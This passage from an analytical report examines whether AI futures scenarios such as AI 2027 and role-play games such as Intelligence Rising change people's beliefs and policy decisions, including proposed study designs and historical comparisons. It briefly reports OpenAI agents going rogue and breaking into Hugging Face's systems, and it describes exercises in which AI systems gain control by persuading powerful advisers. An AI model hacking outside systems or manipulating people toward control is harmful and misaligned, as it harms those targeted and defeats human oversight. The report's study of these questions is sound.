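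Familiarity can't explain why a self-selected audience would react more strongly, because it works in the opposite direction. A representative sample contains more newcomers than the Harvard audience did, and newcomers changed most, so on this basis alone the public should react more. But the Harvard newcomers had given up an evening to hear about the subject, while people in a survey read whatever appears on the screen. Suppose that one adult in 20 would choose to attend such a talk and would raise their estimate by 12 points, and that everyone else would raise theirs by 1 point if they had to sit through it. The average change across the population would be

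(0.05 × 12) + (0.95 × 1) = 1.55 points.

A survey of the whole population and a survey of the audience could then both be right. Readers of AI 2027 also chose to read it, so its authors would learn more about their actual influence from an experiment with people willing to read a long scenario. A politician who wants to know how the public would react needs a representative sample.

### A test of a full scenario

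None of these researchers surveyed participants again weeks later, so nobody knows whether the changes last. They also measured mostly opinions. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment scheduled for June 2026 with three video conditions, is designed to record both opinions and whether participants sign up to learn new skills.

An experiment on AI 2027 could divide readers into four groups. One would read the scenario, another an essay that makes the same argument without a story, a third CFG's five futures, and the last something unrelated. Comparing the scenario with the essay would show what the story adds. Even Wilson's experiment could not show this, because its texts made different arguments. The researchers would ask readers for probabilities immediately after reading and again three months later.

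If answers vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point difference between two groups. They would also have to count the people who gave up halfway. Those who finish a long scenario are probably the ones who like it, so counting only them would bring back the self-selection that random assignment is meant to remove.

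## Whether playing a game changes the players

A game of Intelligence Rising lasts about four hours, while participants in most experiments on AI narratives read for a few minutes. Players also have to act on what they hear, so one could reasonably expect the game to have a larger effect. The game's designers have surveyed players for years but do not appear to have published the results.

### The missing evaluation

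CSER says that it surveys players before and after the game, and also uses observations from the session and the facilitator's own assessment. It says academic papers based on this material "will be published shortly". In 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited a forthcoming study by Lara Mani and others. Mani studies which ways of communicating catastrophic risks work, including role-playing games, according to the University of Cambridge's profile *Dr Lara Mani*. She works at CSER, where the game was developed, so her study would not be fully independent.

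Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, described similar plans in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). It was preparing a paper on how the game affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, and intended to bring in outside experts on evaluation. It also acknowledged that it had not formally published what it had learned from evaluations going back to 2019. As of October 2026, neither Mani's study nor the charity's paper seems to have come out.

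So nobody outside the project knows whether players' answers changed, in which direction, or for how long. The delay may have an ordinary cause, such as lack of time, but readers can't rule out that the changes were small or mixed.

Even without a comparison group, the surveys could show whether players' answers changed much, though not how much of any change came from the game. The charity estimates that 152 people played in 19 recorded games between November 2022 and April 2024. Suppose that all of them estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe before and after playing, and that the changes had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Allowing for some similarity between people in the same game, the charity would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average change of about 4.5 points.

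### What the facilitators noticed

The main evidence about players so far comes from the three people who ran the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the game can greatly change players' beliefs, which was not obvious to them when they started. They think it made discussing transformative AI normal among people who might otherwise have found the subject too speculative for work. Players also saw how rivals can frustrate a good plan, and how important cybersecurity and computing power are.

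The facilitators say that these are impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. A few striking conversations would be enough to show that large changes are possible. Players who have just enjoyed a game are also unlikely to tell the host that it made no difference.

Some of the facilitators' observations describe how people played rather than what they believed. In the first turns, especially in games held before ChatGPT came out, players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. Later in the game they worried more about catastrophe. The facilitators see this as a sign that the game broadens players' views, but the AI in the game also becomes more powerful every turn, so players may just have been responding to that. In almost every game, at least one team advocated AI safety, though the facilitators concede that this could reflect the players'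 existing views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power.

Players often objected to the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators think this objection may reflect a realistic view of markets, or a failure to imagine something that has a precedent in the East India Company. This complicates any evaluation of the game, because the evaluator has to decide whether a player who drops the objection has learned something or been misled.

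The designers also wanted players to conclude that real progress might be faster than they had expected, so they set the game's pace above their own median estimates. They did not mean for players to treat that pace as accurate. If a survey found that players now expected advanced AI sooner, the game would have worked as designed, but the players' new forecasts could be more or less accurate than their old ones.

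### How the facilitators changed

The facilitators have spent far more time with the game than any player, and they say it has changed them too. They became more worried about a war over AI and more accepting of an international agreement under which China comes out ahead. They also have more respect for chance after seeing dice rolls decide the outcome of so many games. They mention Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose individual decisions probably prevented nuclear war. They now believe that giving governments and companies better information will not be enough unless their incentives also change.

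These three people already studied AI for a living, and they ran the games in the years when ChatGPT appeared and AI progress surprised many experts. They acknowledge that their sense of how fast AI may advance could come from their other research as well as from the game.

A facilitator who sees many games end in war may become more worried about war partly because of his own rulings, which may have helped produce those endings. The change of mind about China is harder to explain this way, since no rule rewards the other teams for letting China win.

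### What players say about themselves

Adler played a misaligned AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise, and according to the title of his essay, the crisis simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk. He says the role gave him a sense of what it is like to try to succeed as such a system. The game can't have persuaded him that misalignment is a problem, because he counts himself among the researchers who believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. A survey that measured only people's estimates of the probability of a disaster could miss the kind of change he describes.

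Another player wrote notes comparing two versions of the same exercise. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player expects in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily. The player concluded that China is much less able than the United States to bring about a pause, because it has less computing power and little to offer an American government that is willing to take the risk.

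The player also left the exercise concerned about persuasion. In it, AI systems gained control by advising powerful people, before they were superhuman at persuasion. The player suggested making AI systems more "corrigible", meaning more willing to accept human correction, and limiting their influence over users.

These lessons are much more specific than "AI is dangerous", and experts could examine each one. They also depend on how the game went. The player was not sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the exercise. Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. A single run of each version can't show whether the humans lost because of China's weaker position, the short timeline or the choices its team made.

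Notes like these come mostly from players who had something to report, since those who learned nothing rarely publish an essay about the game.

A longer game may not have a larger effect. The commenter learned about as much in 90 minutes as in six hours, and if others do too, organisers could run four short games in the time one long game takes. But the comparison may be unreliable, because the commenter had less left to learn from whichever game they played second.

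### The Age of Intelligence questionnaire

One group of researchers has published a survey of players of an AI game. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran Age of Intelligence, a megagame (a large role-play in which many teams negotiate at once), for 30 people on 3 December 2024. Some players led countries, others ran companies, and a few acted as journalists or activists. In a typical deal, a country with an ageing population might ask a company for an AI system that monitors patients at home. The company would then have to explain to a facilitator how it would protect patients' data and avoid dangerous errors, and dice would settle the result.

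Palha, Bouwer and colleagues, in *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, analysed questionnaires from 28 of the participants. Eleven said they had learned something about AI and ethics, 10 said a little, 7 said nothing and none said a lot.

The researchers also asked what people could do after the game. The table gives four of the ten answers, with percentages converted into numbers of people.

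| After the game, I can ... | Agree | Disagree | I already had this knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| describe an ethical issue related to privacy or data governance | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| describe an ethical issue related to transparency | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| describe an ethical issue related to accountability | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| explain and justify ways to reduce the ethical risks of AI | 6 | 13 | 9 |

Of the 19 people who did not already know how to reduce the risks, 13 still felt unable to explain it afterwards. This is disappointing because companies had to justify this kind of solution during play. Players seem to have learned the name of a problem more easily than a way of dealing with it.

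The evidence is weak. Palha and colleagues surveyed people only after the game, had no comparison group and relied on people's own judgement of what they had learned. At least three of the 28 had helped to facilitate the game. Most of these weaknesses would tend to make the game look better than it was, yet nobody said they had learned a lot.

Many players enjoyed the game and liked negotiating and depending on one another, although some found it chaotic or had trouble knowing what to do. An organiser who judged the event by how much players enjoyed it would probably have thought it taught more than it did. The questionnaire covered the ethics of AI, not the chance of catastrophe, so it can't show whether such a game changes players' views of extreme risks.

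### The evidence from climate games

Researchers know more about World Climate, a role-play in which participants act as delegates to the United Nations climate negotiations. Each delegation offers to cut its emissions, and the organisers enter the offers into a computer model called C-ROADS to see how much the world would warm. The first round of offers usually falls well short of the target, so the delegates have to negotiate again.

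Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Role-Play with Interactive Simulation to Motivate Informed Climate Action*, compared surveys from before and after 39 role-play sessions in eight countries, with more than 2,000 participants. After playing, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and more hope, and were more inclined to learn about the subject and act on it. Americans who opposed government regulation of free markets, a group that tends to be more sceptical about climate change, gained as much as the others.

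People whose sense of urgency grew also tended to become more willing to act, but gains in knowledge were not linked to greater willingness. The game may therefore motivate people mainly through their feelings. A player of an AI game could likewise leave determined to act without understanding the problem any better.

The sample is far larger than in any survey of AI game players, but the study had no comparison group, so its results are open to the same doubts as the Harvard survey's. Participants who said they intended to act may also not have done so.

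Most climate games are for students or the general public. One exception, which is more like Intelligence Rising, dealt with climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Its players were scientists and non-governmental observers of the international negotiations, so they already knew and cared about the subject. The researchers found that the game made tipping points feel closer and more real to the players. CSER wants transformative AI to "feel more plausible" to its players, and this study suggests that a game can have that effect even on a well-informed audience. The finding does not show that the players' estimates of the risk became more accurate.

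*A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) combined studies that compared educational computer games with conventional teaching. The studies of learning covered 5,547 people. Those who played learned more, by 0.29 of a standard deviation, so the average player did better than about 61 per cent of those taught conventionally. Players also remembered more later, by 0.36 of a standard deviation. The games were not reliably more motivating than conventional teaching. They worked better when people played in groups, had several sessions, or received other teaching as well.

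Intelligence Rising is usually played in a single session, but people play it in groups, and the debrief adds some teaching. Its comparison with the games in the meta-analysis is limited, because those games ran on computers and mostly taught things with right or wrong answers.

#### Why the climate results carry over only in part

The climate studies make it plausible that a few hours of role-play can change how people feel about a distant danger, including people with different politics. A game about AI might well have the same effect.

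A game can change players' beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. Climate scientists broadly agree that human emissions are warming the world and that much deeper cuts would limit the damage. If participants in World Climate learn this from a model that scientists have checked against other models and past data, their beliefs become more accurate. No such model exists for AI, and experts disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, so nobody can tell whether an AI game has made a player's estimate of either more accurate.

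AI games can still teach facts that experts agree on. A player could learn, for example, that a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without repeating its training, or that the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan. An evaluator could test knowledge of these facts in the same way as knowledge of the climate. Disputed questions, such as the date of the first AGI, belong in a separate part of the survey, where a changed answer counts as neither a success nor a failure.

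### What a sound test would take

A convincing study would assign people at random to play the game or to do something else, and then compare their answers. The number of games it needs depends on several assumptions:

- The game changes the average estimate of some risk by 6 percentage points, about the same as the rise at the Harvard event.
- The standard deviation is 20 points. If individual answers vary by 30 points, as in the example for readers of AI 2027, taking account of what each person answered beforehand could reduce the unexplained variation to about 20. This would require a correlation of about 0.75 between a person's two answers.
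- The study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, with the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.
- Each game has 10 players, and the correlation between the answers of people in the same game is 0.1.

Both groups play in this version, one of them a game on an unrelated subject. If every player's answer were independent of the others, the number of people needed in each group would be

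2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 6² ≈ 174.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent threshold and the 80 per cent chance of detection.

But the answers are not independent. Ten people who have just lived through the same invented war, with the same facilitator, will probably resemble one another more than ten people from different games. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by

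1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9.

That gives 174 × 1.9 ≈ 331 players, or about 33 games, in each group. The whole study would need about 66 games and 660 players. The 43 games that the facilitators studied took nearly four years, so at that rate the experiment would take almost six years.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, especially the correlation within games, for which nobody appears to have published a figure.

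| Change to the assumptions | Players in each group | Games in each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 33 |
| No correlation within games | 174 | 17 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 488 | 49 |
| 20 players in each game | 505 | 25 |
| Effect of 10 points | 119 | 12 |

Doubling the number of players in each game reduces the number of games needed by only a quarter, because the extra players share the same story as the others in their game.

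#### A cheaper version

Researchers could halve the number of games by using a waiting list. When an organisation books the game, the researchers would choose at random which volunteers play now and which play a few months later. Both groups would answer the same survey before and after the first set of games. The people still waiting have not shared a game, so their answers should be closer to independent. On the same assumptions, 33 games and about 174 people on the waiting list would be enough.

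This design controls for self-selection by comparing people who are equally keen to play, but the comparison group does no activity. If players changed more, the reason might be the role-play, the debrief or four hours spent on AI with interested colleagues. A client deciding whether to pay for a game or a seminar would need a comparison with a group that spends the same time on a talk and discussion covering the same material. If the game were only slightly better than the seminar, detecting the difference would take many more groups. Detecting a difference of 3 points instead of 6, for example, takes four times as many people.

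Whatever the comparison, the researchers should assign roles at random and survey people again after several months.

They could also vary the speed of AI progress. Half of the groups would play with the usual fast timeline and half with a slower one, and everyone would hear in the debrief that the designers had chosen the pace. Afterwards, players would say when they expect AI systems like those in the game to exist in reality. If players of the fast version gave earlier dates, the debrief had not stopped them from treating an assumption of the game as information about the world.

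## Whether scenarios and games change decisions

A person can leave a game or finish a scenario with new beliefs and never have occasion to use them. Most students who play Intelligence Rising will never negotiate an AI treaty. For an exercise to change a decision, five things have to happen:

1. Somebody who may face the decision reads the scenario or plays the game.
2. The experience changes that person's view of a danger or of what to do about it.
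3. The person has the authority to act on the new view, or can persuade somebody who does.
4. They act.
5. They would not have done the same thing without the exercise.

Suppose that 200 officials play a game and 30 per cent of them change an important view. If 20 per cent of those have authority over the matter, a quarter of that group act, and a quarter of the actions would not have happened anyway, the expected number of changed decisions is

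200 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.75.

The figures are invented, but a well-attended and persuasive series of games could easily change nothing. It could also change one decision about a pandemic or a nuclear arsenal and be worth many times its cost.

Organisers often publish who attended but seldom know what happened next, so this section sorts the cases below into three grades of evidence. *Attendance* means the public record shows only that somebody took part or read the work. *Plausible influence* means a later decision fits the exercise, but other causes could explain it. *Credited influence* means a decision-maker has said, or an official document records, that the exercise contributed. Even credited influence leaves open whether the exercise changed the decision, because people can't be sure what they would otherwise have done and may have reasons to give generous credit.

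### Three cases from other fields

The television film *The Day After* shows a nuclear war and its effects on Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched it when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (Feldman and Sigelman, 1985) compared people's answers before and after the broadcast and found only limited effects on their opinions about nuclear policy.

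President Ronald Reagan had watched the film six weeks earlier. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Admirers of the film, including its director, Nicholas Meyer, have linked the treaty to the film.

The diary is good evidence that the film affected Reagan, the viewer with the most authority, but poor evidence that it led to the treaty. In the same entry he concluded that the country needed a deterrent and had to make sure that there was never a nuclear war, which he already believed. He had called for a missile defence to make nuclear weapons obsolete in March 1983, and new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany within days of the broadcast. That autumn he also sat through a sobering briefing on US plans for nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev,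 without whom there would probably have been no treaty, came to power in 1985. The film may have influenced the treaty by adding to Reagan's sense of urgency, but several larger causes lie between the diary and the treaty.

Dark Winter is more closely connected to what the government did afterwards. In June 2001 a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, the Washington think tank CSIS and two partners ran this two-day exercise simulating a smallpox attack on the United States. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and the governor of Oklahoma played himself. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, who helped design the exercise, described it in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002). The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine, far too few to contain the outbreak.

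Several participants testified to Congress that summer, and Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly watched a video of the exercise soon after the 11 September attacks. In November 2001 the government ordered another 155 million doses to build a stockpile large enough for every American. A year later President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and health workers.

The government therefore bought what the players had lacked. But it had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, and the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters came between the exercise and the larger order. Dark Winter may have given officials an idea of what to buy once real attacks had made them willing to spend. Its influence is plausible, as the film's is, and the case for it is stronger.

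A game that influences a decision may not improve it. Dark Winter's designers assumed that each infected person would infect about ten others, which critics considered much too high. Under Bush's plan, the government hoped to vaccinate roughly half a million civilian health workers, but fewer than 40,000 accepted. Many health workers judged that the vaccine's side effects were a greater danger to them than an attack.

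The relevant officials learned the right lesson from the Crimson Contagion exercise, but this made little visible difference. The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the exercise between January and August 2019 with other federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. The scenario was an influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. The New York Times article *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded* (Sanger, Lipton and colleagues, 2020) described the results. A draft government report from October 2019 listed confusion over who was in charge, too little money and shortages of medical equipment.

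The United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19 in January 2020, and the same problems appeared. Officials couldn't have built mask factories in the three months after the report, so the case can't show that they would have gone on ignoring it. But they could have settled who was in charge in much less time. Agencies had the authority and the information but didn't act.

### The vice-president and AI 2027

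The most powerful known reader of AI 2027 is JD Vance. In a May 2025 interview, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo, an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast. Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

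The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the exchange at length in *AI #117*, and the rest of it makes it look less likely that Vance changed his mind much. Vance expected a "relatively slow pace of change" in the economy and thought that truck drivers would keep their jobs and get more sleep. In AI 2027, AI transforms the economy within a few years. Vance's greatest worry was that young people would talk to chatbots instead of dating one another. He also feared the collapse of cybersecurity and AI interference with communications in space. He may have taken some of these concerns from the scenario, but he did not say so.

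Vance's earlier statements don't settle whether the scenario changed his views. In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 appeared, he compared AI to the steam engine at a summit in Paris and warned that excessive regulation could kill it (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). He sounded more worried in May, but he was answering a question from Douthat about loss of control rather than giving a speech to governments and companies. There is no record of how he would have answered that question before he read the scenario.

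Readers of the interview disagreed about what he had learned. Mowshowitz took the answer as an "opening bid" from someone who might support a pause if China joined it. The critical essay *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* cites the same answer as a sign that people read the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. The answer fits both readings because the plot contains both a misaligned AI and a close Chinese rival, so a reader who already worries about China can finish it with that worry confirmed.

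Vance can advise the president but can't order a pause himself, and no policy appears to have followed from his reading. More than a year later, *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (The Atlantic, 2026) still found it unclear how his thinking might become policy. This report grades his case as attendance, although he is unusually senior.

According to Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, a second White House official, senior policy adviser Sriram Krishnan, was angry when one of the scenario's creators moved the AGI forecast to a later date. A scenario can thus also make an official less receptive to the next warning. Marcus is a long-standing critic of AI 2027, and he may describe Krishnan's reaction in stronger terms than Krishnan would.

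The AI Futures Project has since turned to proposals that address Vance's doubt more directly. Kokotajlo discussed one on a podcast from Lawfare, a law and national security publication. Under this plan, the United States and China would be extremely open about their AI research, so that neither has to race against what it imagines the other is doing. The project offers the plan as an example of scenario scrutiny. No government has announced that it will adopt the plan.

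### Officials who took part

On 21 July 2026, members of the US House committees on homeland security and on China played a war game at an event hosted by CSIS. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), the players included Shri Thanedar, a Democrat. In the scenario, which the House Committee on Homeland Security described in a press release, China holds a huge military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027, and hackers begin to attack American ports, railways and airports. An AI agent trained on public documents about both countries' cyber strategies simulated the attacks. The legislators played officials and advisers who had to choose which networks to defend first and decide whether sending forces would deter China or make matters worse.

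The game reached people with the authority to write laws, but it took place behind closed doors, and the only published reaction is a statement from Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members' participation. He called for "a decisive American lead in the AI race". That conclusion is close to the premise of the game, which was about a Chinese attack. McCaul also mentioned extensive briefings from private companies, so any change in his views could not be attributed to the game alone.

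Two days later, two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order companies to turn off dangerous AI systems. They acted in light of OpenAI's admission that its models had gone out of control and hacked another company's systems, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. An organiser who credited a game with every measure introduced soon afterwards would therefore have wrongly included this bill.

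RAND's Day After AGI games have included both former and current officials. The 26 games on economic disruption drew former government officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Shenk, Girven and colleagues. The former officials may still have contacts in government, but they no longer make its decisions. The European sessions included serving senior officials, and the UK government's AI Security Institute helped to develop them. Shamir and colleagues list what participants wanted to have in place, such as agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, but do not mention any government acting on the list. No public government document appears to attribute a decision to a RAND game on AGI.

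The same holds for smaller events. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes how the advocacy group and Fairfax County, Virginia, brought public-safety leaders and federal officials together in January 2025 to practise responding to AI attacks on emergency services. A county can change its emergency procedures without a new law, so a researcher looking for small, quick decisions might do better to start with counties than with Congress.

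Brammer and colleagues count more than 250 participants in Intelligence Rising, from governments, technology companies, think tanks and elsewhere. The total does not cover their seniority or what they did afterwards. Google DeepMind thought enough of the method to help design its own game about science, though this was only a decision to run more games.

### A playbook that came out of two exercises

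In the best-documented case of an exercise being credited with influence, the result was more modest than a treaty or a vaccine stockpile. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises on security incidents involving AI, which it describes in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The JCDC is the agency's partnership with industry and other governments.

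More than 50 specialists attended the four-hour session in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They included staff from Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The agency kept the details of the incident secret but said it reflected threats already in circulation. The players worked on how companies and the government could share information. Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, hosted the other session.

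CISA then published a playbook for cooperation during such incidents and said that insights from about 150 specialists in the two exercises had shaped it. The exercises reached people with relevant jobs, and CISA had the authority to write the playbook.

The remaining doubt is what would have happened without the exercises. CISA had already planned to put the lessons into a playbook, so the exercises probably affected what it said more than whether it was written. A round of written comments from the same 150 people might have produced much the same text. CISA also ran the exercises itself and had an incentive to call them useful. It could answer the question fairly easily by publishing the draft from before the first session and marking the passages that players' experiences had changed.

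This success is also weak evidence that games set in the 2030s would work. The subject was close to the participants' daily work, they largely agreed on the aim, and an author was already waiting for their suggestions. None of these conditions holds for a treaty on radically transformative AI.

### What AI companies rehearse

Top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to an October 2026 Axios report republished by the news site Ya Libnan. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

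OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss "a range of potential scenarios" and said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster* also quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called one warning, about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet, "far-fetched".

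Executives have more direct authority over AI development than almost any other players, and could pause a training run the next morning. But the planning Axios describes is mostly about what happens outside the company. It focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the executives expect no regulation to pass now but want to influence the laws legislators turn to after a disaster. The planners assume that Democrats would move fast to restrict AI, but would be hindered by divisions within the party, the economy's dependence on AI investment and the spread of freely downloadable models.

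The exercises could plausibly have led to the lobbying. But a company that expects new laws would lobby anyway, and executives may have decided to talk to Congress before rehearsing the arguments. The report doesn't mention any safeguard, delayed release or budget that came out of a session. A company could have made such changes and kept them confidential, which is a general problem with judging private exercises from outside.

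No named official, legislator or executive appears to have publicly attributed a law, a budget, a company's safety policy or a change of career to an AI scenario or game. People rarely explain their decisions this way, so the lack of such statements is weak evidence that scenarios and games had no influence. But without them, claims of great influence rest on who took part.

### What moved Congress

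Legislators sometimes say what changed their minds about AI. In September 2026, several cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that lawmakers "were jolted awake". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites unnamed sources who said the resignation had largely motivated a Senate bill on AI safety.

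The policy adviser Sam Silverman explained the effect in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, saying that most politicians had never before heard directly from a researcher and that it was "a wake-up call". Coxon warned of the same danger as AI 2027 and, like Kokotajlo, had left a leading AI company. But Coxon spoke a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, so legislators had a real incident in mind when they heard him.

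Written scenarios and games may have prepared some legislators to take the warning seriously. Someone who had already imagined AI agents attacking a company might have understood the Hugging Face incident faster. Dark Winter may have had a similar effect after 11 September. Such an effect would hardly show in the reasons legislators give, and it is easy to claim the same for any earlier book, film or briefing. A researcher would need to show that legislators who had played a game or read a scenario responded differently from similar legislators who had not.

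The incident and the resignation had not yet changed the law either. The same article reported little sign that a deadlocked Congress would pass its first law on AI models. If events this dramatic do not lead to action, a four-hour game is unlikely to do so on its own.

### Preparation for a crisis

Organisers can reasonably reply that exercises prepare people for an emergency, so nobody should expect them to change decisions before one happens. RAND designed its Day After AGI games with such emergencies in mind.

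The reply is hard to refute. Before a crisis, a lack of results is not evidence against the exercise, and after a badly handled one, the organiser can say that it would have gone worse without the exercise. To make the claim testable, organisers have to say in advance what should improve. They might predict that officials who have played will agree faster on who is in charge, or will contact the AI company sooner.

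Some of the benefit should also be visible before any crisis, because agencies can fix the gaps that players find, such as a missing plan. Organisers could publish a list of the gaps after each exercise and report a year later which ones the responsible agencies had closed. For the sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, they would check in the summer of 2027 whether the three governments had set thresholds for an AI crisis. They would also need to check comparable governments that had no session, because the Hugging Face incident may prompt governments to set thresholds anyway.

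An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could take 40 agencies that want an exercise and choose 20 at random to hold one now, while the others wait. Nine months later, all 40 would face an unannounced drill, and judges who don't know which agencies have practised would decide whether each one handled it adequately. The drill would involve a different emergency, because agencies that had practised might otherwise pass simply by having seen the same problem before. If 15 of the practised agencies and 5 of the others passed, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 4 times in 1,000 if the exercise made no difference. If the figures were 12 and 8, chance would do so about a third of the time, and the study would be inconclusive.

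A drill still lacks the fear and politics of a real emergency, so researchers also have to study real incidents. One such incident involves OpenAI, which took part in the government's exercise in Reston in 2024 and whose agents broke into Hugging Face two years later. A Senate subcommittee that deals with disaster management is already investigating the break-in. It could ask whether anyone at OpenAI, Hugging Face or the cybersecurity agency opened the playbook that week, whether the people who responded had been in Reston, and how long it took them to reach one another.

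## When an illustration is taken for a prediction

Many people who know AI 2027 only by name think it predicted AGI for 2027, which begins in less than three months. AI 2027 made a weaker claim, which its authors have revised several times, but their presentation also contributed to the misunderstanding.

### What the authors said about 2027

Scott Alexander subtitled *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept the story in 2027, which was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, partly because the date "would be annoying to change". Others on the team, including Alexander, had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario",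 meaning that events had about a one in five chance of moving at least that fast.

The scenario's own website was less clear. The AI Futures Project calls the story "our best guess" on the opening page and says it aimed for predictive accuracy, while Kokotajlo's later median was in a footnote. By the definitions used here, AI 2027 is a scenario with forecasts attached. A reader who saw only the title and first paragraph could reasonably have thought 2027 was one of those forecasts.

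Kokotajlo has since said that only one of his three favourite titles, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better in hindsight. Lifland has defended building a story around the most likely year, as long as it is not an extreme case and the authors are open about what it represents.

### The most likely year and the median

In a forecast of when AGI will arrive, the most likely year (the mode) can be well before the year by which arrival is 50 per cent likely (the median). These invented probabilities show how.

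| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 19% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 8% | 59% |
| 2031–2035 | 16% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | – |

The mode is 2027, the single most likely year, and the median is in 2029. Someone with these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is an 81 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive then. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because an event can come only a little earlier than expected but decades later.

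If a journalist reports the mode one year and the median the next, the forecaster in the table will seem to have pushed their AGI forecast back two years, even though none of their numbers changed. Something similar happened to AI 2027 in January 2026, after the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects to articles in several publications, including the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror. Some articles compared the old mode with the new model's prediction. Some also attributed the model's default dates to Kokotajlo, when they came from Lifland's settings.

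The business magazine Inc. used the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". AI 2027's authors had not predicted this. In their story, AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, and only in one of the two endings.

The project accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. It changed the model's default settings to Kokotajlo's. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the authors say they also wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained a mistake.

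### How the dates moved

The table gives the two main forecasters' median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
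|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

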